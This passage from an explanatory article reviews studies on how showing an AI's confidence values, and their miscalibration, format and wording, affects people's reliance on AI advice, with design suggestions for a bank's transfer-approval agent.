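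The second study tested three ways to better calibrate people's confidence in their own predictions, without any AI advice. Some participants gave reasons why they might be wrong, some bet on their predictions, and some practiced on 20 cases with feedback on whether they were too confident or not confident enough. All three groups became more accurate than a control group, but only those who gave reasons or practiced with feedback had better-calibrated confidence. Giving reasons was more tiring.

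Ma and colleagues chose the feedback for their third study, in which 117 people received advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. People who had practiced with feedback were more accurate than those who had not, rejected correct advice less often, and followed the more confident party more often. But they were already right 78% of the time before they saw any advice, and the advice did not significantly improve on that. Much of the benefit therefore probably came from making better predictions themselves, and the 20 extra practice cases may explain some of it.

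Following the more confident party also led to mistakes in some cases, even though the AI in these studies was well calibrated. In the first study's test cases, the AI was right on six of the ten cases where its confidence averaged 0.6 and on nine of the ten where it averaged 0.9. Someone who followed this rule could accept the AI's one confident mistake or reject any of its six unsure but correct answers. In cases like these, people who had received feedback made more mistakes than those who had not.

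Showing the AI's confidence can also change people's confidence in themselves. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) found that participants' self-confidence moved toward the AI's. This can improve calibration when an underconfident person sees a more confident AI, or an overconfident person sees a less confident one. In other cases, it can make calibration worse. It also weakens the rule of following whichever of the two is more confident, because the person's confidence is no longer independent of the AI's.

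Showing the AI's confidence helped in *Engaging with AI* (2025), though it did not in some other studies. Participants who saw the confidence relied on the AI more when it was right and less when it was wrong, while explanations did not immediately change reliance. The effect seems to depend on the task and on what people can contribute, so a bank should test the display with its own employees and measure their final accuracy as well as their reliance.

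### What happens when the values are wrong

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, changed only the confidence values and kept the AI's accuracy at 70%. In the first of two experiments, 126 people guessed which of three cities a photograph came from, saw the AI's suggestion and confidence, and made a final choice. The average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group:

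| Average confidence shown | Advice adopted | Gain in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 40% | 6.5 |
| 70% (calibrated) | 57% | 11.9 |
| 80% (too high) | 70% | 7.2 |

Confidence values that were 10 points too high or too low removed about 40% of the benefit of the advice. Participants rejected more correct advice when the values were too low and followed more wrong advice when the values were too high. Only 29% recognized that the AI was underconfident and only 26% recognized that it was overconfident, even though they had already worked with it in a separate set of tasks.

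In the second experiment, Li, Yang and colleagues told another 126 people whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated. These participants also learned whether each answer in the first set of tasks was correct. About three quarters now recognized the miscalibration. They followed less wrong advice from the overconfident AI, but they also rejected more of its right advice, and their final accuracy did not significantly improve. Their trust in the AI's predictions fell from 5.2 to 4.4, although the predictions were as accurate as before.

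People who learn that a confidence value is too high may distrust the advice as a whole instead of just adjusting the value downward. If a builder knows that recommendations marked 0.8 are right only about 70% of the time, it is better to change the number to 0.7 before showing it than to add a warning.

### Percentages, frequencies and words

The same value can appear as "96%", as "right 96 times out of 100 in similar cases" or as "very likely to be right". Zhang, Liao and Bellamy tested only frequencies, so we can't tell from their results whether percentages would have worked better.

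Rounding to "out of ten" can matter more than the choice between these two formats. With a threshold of 0.98, a bank should treat transfers at 0.96 and 0.99 differently, but both would appear as "10 times out of 10". If a wrong transfer costs 100, the average cost is 4 at 0.96 and 1 at 0.99. Using "out of 100" keeps the two values distinct, as 96 and 99.

Words express confidence less precisely than numbers. An employee who reads "likely" can't tell whether the agent's confidence in a transfer is above a threshold of 0.95. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) cites research that people find words more natural and intuitive, while numbers are less ambiguous. The paper also found that models could learn to express their uncertainty about equally well in either form, so ease of training is not a strong reason to choose words.

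If a builder does use words, people understand some more consistently than others. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) describes a review by Mosteller and Youtz of 20 studies and 52 expressions. Different groups of people broadly agreed on what most of the expressions meant, but not on "possible". Later research still includes "possible" among five phrases that could form a standard scale, along with "very likely", "likely", "unlikely" and "very unlikely". The disagreement is a good reason to leave "possible" out or print a number next to it. People also interpret negative wording less precisely, so "likely to be right" is probably clearer than "unlikely to be wrong".

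Language models interpret words such as "likely" much as people do, but a model's own estimate of whether the statement is true distorts its interpretation. For example, a model might take "likely" to mean a higher probability in a statement it already rates as true than in one it rates as doubtful. Software that passes a confidence value from one agent to another should therefore pass the number instead of a word.

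Cautious wording can change how much people rely on an AI without helping them judge when to rely on it. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes research in which hedging made people less confident and less likely to accept answers, but no more accurate. Cautious wording also doesn't always reduce trust. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) cites a study by Xu and colleagues in which people trusted a model more when it expressed a medium level of uncertainty.

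People also judge an AI by its record. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* describes a study by Rechkemmer and Yin in which people's acceptance of an AI's answers depended more on the accuracy they had observed than on the AI's stated confidence. Participants in van der Waa and colleagues' survey also rated past experience as important. A bank could therefore show the record behind the number, such as "96% (478 of 500 earlier transfers with about this value were right)". This would also let an employee see when the number is based on only a few cases.
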